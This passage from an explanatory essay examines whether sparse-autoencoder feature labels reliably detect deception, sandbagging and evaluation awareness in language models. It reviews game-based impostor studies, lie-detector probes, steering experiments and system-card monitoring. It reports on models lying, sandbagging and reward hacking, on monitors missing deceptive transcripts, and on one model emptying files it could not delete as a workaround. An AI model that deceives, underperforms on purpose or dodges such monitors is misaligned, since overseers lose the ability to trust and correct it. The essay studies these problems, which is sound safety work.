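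The features come from the same Goodfire service that DeLeeuw and colleagues used. The table gives each feature's AUROC for distinguishing impostors from crewmates, which is the chance that a randomly chosen example from one group has a higher activation than a randomly chosen example from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that activations tend to be higher in the wrong group.

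| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Two features did well, but the labels were not a reliable way to find them. The feature for "contexts involving deception" was more active for crewmates, the honest side. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to the analysis of deception, which would make sense because crewmates spend the game working out who is lying. Someone who searched the labels for "deception" could have picked either this feature or the one that scored 0.851. Four honesty features scored 0.500, the score of a feature that is never active.

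Steering with the best features did not make the model more honest. The impostors played as usual under gentle steering, and the model started to hallucinate when the steering was stronger. This doesn't contradict the detection result, because Arad and colleagues found that the features that respond to a concept are usually different from those that promote it.

A feature with a high AUROC can also miss many examples, because AUROC measures how well the feature ranks examples, not how many it catches at a particular threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) used probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations. A combined detector for several kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.943. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 35.9% of the deceptive runs, close to the 30% in the invented example above. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe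 with an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset caught none of the dataset's 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

The Among Us result is also confounded, because the prompt states each impostor's role and the comparison is between roles rather than between true and false statements. A feature that responds to the text "You are an Impostor" could score well without responding to deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their detectors might work for uninteresting reasons of this kind.

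*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset that separates the two properties. It sorts statements from Among Us games by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false, which gives the four cells of a factorial design:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmate | honest role, no lie | honest role, lie |
| Impostor | deceptive role, no lie | deceptive role, lie |

A feature for lying should be active when either crewmates or impostors lie, while a feature for the impostor's role should be active whether or not the impostor is lying. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 crewmate lies by adding an instruction for the model to state a particular falsehood. Those lies may differ from the impostors' lies in other ways, but the dataset can still be used to test the most obvious alternative label, the impostor's role.

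Researchers can avoid labeling features by training a detector on examples of lies, but the examples can contain confounds too. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognize their own lies in half of 12 situations. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play. The detectors seemed to have learned what lies looked like in each training situation. Hopkins and colleagues also found it hard to decide what counted as a lie. When GPT-5 reviewed their decisions with full background information, it changed about a quarter of them.

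Training lie detectors on sparse-autoencoder features instead of the original activations doesn't clearly help. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the two kinds of probes detected lies in Gemma 2 27B about equally well, although the features helped some probes when the lies involved pressure to cause harm.

### A feature for misrepresenting ability

Another feature in Goodfire's dictionary has the label "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". That sounds like sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. If the label were right, suppressing the feature might reveal what a sandbagging model can really do.

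Researchers tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model answered 58.6% correctly under a normal prompt and 15.6% under a prompt that induced sandbagging. The researchers kept the sandbagging prompt and steered with each of 15 hand-picked features at four strengths. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

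recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

A steered accuracy of 37.1%, for example, is a recovery of 50%. Some features related to sandbagging or to recognizing a test recovered more accuracy than unrelated features, and about as much as some features for expertise or truthfulness. But strengthening a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered accuracy, and nobody could explain why. A feature about emphasizing accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect, although one would expect an effect from its label.

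Part of any recovery may come from disruption rather than greater honesty. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. The sandbagging model scored below that, which suggests that it often recognized the right answer and avoided it. Steering that merely scrambled its choices would raise accuracy to 25%, a recovery of 22%. The measure also leaves out refusals and gibberish, so it can understate the damage from steering. Steering with random directions of the same size would show how much recovery to expect from disruption alone.

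Telling the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated also recovered accuracy. The researchers call the steering results ambiguous and doubt that sandbagging when instructed to resembles a model's own attempt to hide its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), simple methods based on a model's activations could not consistently distinguish sandbagging from ordinary poor performance.

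### Deception features and claims of experience

The most widely discussed claim based on deception labels is about models' reports of their own experience. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focusing and continuously feed their output back into their input. After this prompt, models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families usually described some subjective experience. After most of the control prompts, all of the models except Claude 4 Opus usually denied having any.

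To test whether these reports were role-play, Berg and colleagues used Goodfire's labels to choose deception and role-play features in Llama 3.3 70B, including "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial, they gave the model the focusing prompt, steered with two to four of these features together, and asked whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and in 16% with them strengthened.

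They had expected that if the reports of experience were role-play, strengthening role-play would produce more of them, but it produced fewer. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that models may be role-playing when they deny having experience. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

This inference depends on the labels correctly describing how the features affect the model's output. An unexpected steering result can mean that the model is unusual or that the label is wrong. Berg and colleagues ran three checks for other explanations.

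They applied the same steering to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The model gave truthful answers 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them strengthened, and it was more truthful under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. When they steered the model after the control prompts, it never reported experience. They also tried prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, to see whether suppression simply released the model from its safety training. Suppression did not produce more of this content. The average toxicity rating was higher with the features strengthened (2.05 out of 5, compared with 1.00), though there were only 20 trials.

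The TruthfulQA result is the most important of these checks. It is good evidence that the steering affects more than talk about consciousness, but weaker evidence that the features control deception. The result compares two steered models, so suppressing the features may have made the answers more truthful, or strengthening them may have made the answers worse. TruthfulQA measures whether an answer is correct, and an answer can repeat a misconception without being deceptive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that probes for instructed dishonesty did not work on ordinary TruthfulQA answers, and suggested that this was because the model wasn't trying to be dishonest there.

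Two of the labels also appear in the game studies. The feature labeled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" was fairly good at identifying impostors, which gives some support for its use. But suppressing "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop Llama from lying about being a snail. If suppression doesn't make the model honest about its role in a game, it is risky to assume that it does so for consciousness. However, the pressure to win may have been too strong for the steering to overcome.

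Berg and colleagues describe no comparison with random or unrelated features. Without one, the change from 96% to 16% could reflect some other property, such as a willingness to give short, agreeable answers. Many replies under suppression were similar to "Yes. I am." The control prompts show that suppression doesn't always produce a yes, but they don't show how it affects other questions asked after the focusing prompt. A useful test would be to ask "Are you a human being?" after that prompt. If suppression also produced a yes there, it would not be restoring honesty.

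The focusing prompt tells the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". A model that follows this instruction is less likely to describe itself as a computer program, regardless of what it represents about its own experience.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes another explanation, that a model may copy human descriptions of experience from its training data without representing this as a performance. The deception features would then have no role in the model's claims of experience. Berg and colleagues mention this possibility, but it doesn't by itself explain why steering with the features changed the answers so much. *Who Put the I in AI?* also makes a more general point about steering that is harder to answer. If changing a representation changes a self-report, the report depends on that representation, but it need not depend on the inner state it describes.

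In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models more than 100 questions about consciousness and used classifiers trained to detect what a model believes, as opposed to what it says. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This counts against the idea that models are role-playing when they deny experience, but the classifiers could have their own confounds. Kaiser and Enderby also suggest that steering with the deception features may make a model believe it is sentient, rather than stop it from lying about it.

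Steering results give a more general reason for caution. Ronge, Maier and colleagues (2026) reproduced basic steering with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, but they found that the effects varied greatly with layer, steering strength and context, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026).

The labels came to look more certain as other writers repeated the result. The Decoder's *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* says the features raise or lower the model's tendency to role-play or deceive. The labels suggest this, but the experiment didn't establish it. The essay *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* then assumes that the denials are role-play and applies this to Claude, arguing that training Claude to express uncertainty about its experience trains it to be dishonest. It does acknowledge that nobody has suppressed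 a deception feature in Claude, and asks Anthropic to run the experiment.

Checking the original labels has become harder. Goodfire retired its public steering interface in February 2026, according to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The Llama dictionary was also available for download, but the copy that DeLeeuw and colleagues used had no labels. Anyone repeating the experiment with that copy must first work out which of about 65,000 features the researchers used.

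### Feature labels in system cards

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with new models, and Anthropic's now include evidence from inside the model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness (its recognition that it may be in a test). Anthropic then measured the effects on the model's behavior in honeypot scenarios, which give a model a chance to misbehave, and in longer conversations with an auditor.

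A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may behave badly in use. To check for this, some experiments inhibit a representation labeled as recognition of a test and observe whether the model misbehaves. The conclusion depends on whether that label is correct. If the model does misbehave, it may have been behaving well because it recognized the test, or the intervention may have impaired its judgment. Inhibiting random directions by the same amount can help separate these explanations. Researchers can test the label itself with controlled stimuli, for example by presenting the same request with and without signs that it is a test.

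Anthropic uses labeled features on a larger scale in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, the company chose features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated system then regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those that activated these features unusually strongly. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic again selected features by comparing contrasting texts, and people reviewed groups of flagged transcripts.

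This is a much safer way to use an uncertain label, because the feature only helps to find transcripts that people then read. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and the evidence of misconduct comes from what the model did. A miss is still serious, because nobody reads the transcript.

The number of flagged transcripts is also weak evidence of how common deception is. The threshold was the 99th percentile of activation. If that percentile comes from the same set of 100,000 transcripts, the system will flag about 1,000 for each feature, whether the set contains no deceptive transcripts or 5,000. If there are 5,000, a deception feature could flag at most 20% of them. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help estimate how many deceptive ones it missed.

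Some labels in the card name inner states. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the same online summary, describes a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It was active on words such as "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying some files because it could not delete them. The transcript shows the workaround, and the activation suggests that the model represented something about wrongdoing, but this does not establish whether that was guilt, a judgment that the action was wrong, or only the word "dishonest". The cue-word tests that Ma and colleagues used on supposed reasoning features would help. One version of the transcript could keep the workaround but drop the moral vocabulary, and another could use "dishonest" in a harmless discussion.

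The card contains some caveats. Anthropic devotes a section to the "dual role" of features for "transgressive action", which suggests that they do more than promote such actions. The summary also includes a warning that the output of one of the card's methods may be confabulated, though Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it appears consistently in that output at different positions in the text. Consistency reduces the risk of random error, but it is less helpful against a confound present throughout the transcript, such as its subject.

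A smaller study, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, is more explicit that its labels are qualitative shorthand. It warns that they describe correlations and not mechanisms unless the features are also steered or removed. In a control relevant to monitoring, the features distinguished concealment from confession when the researcher analyzed only the model's responses, but not when the analysis included the full conversation.
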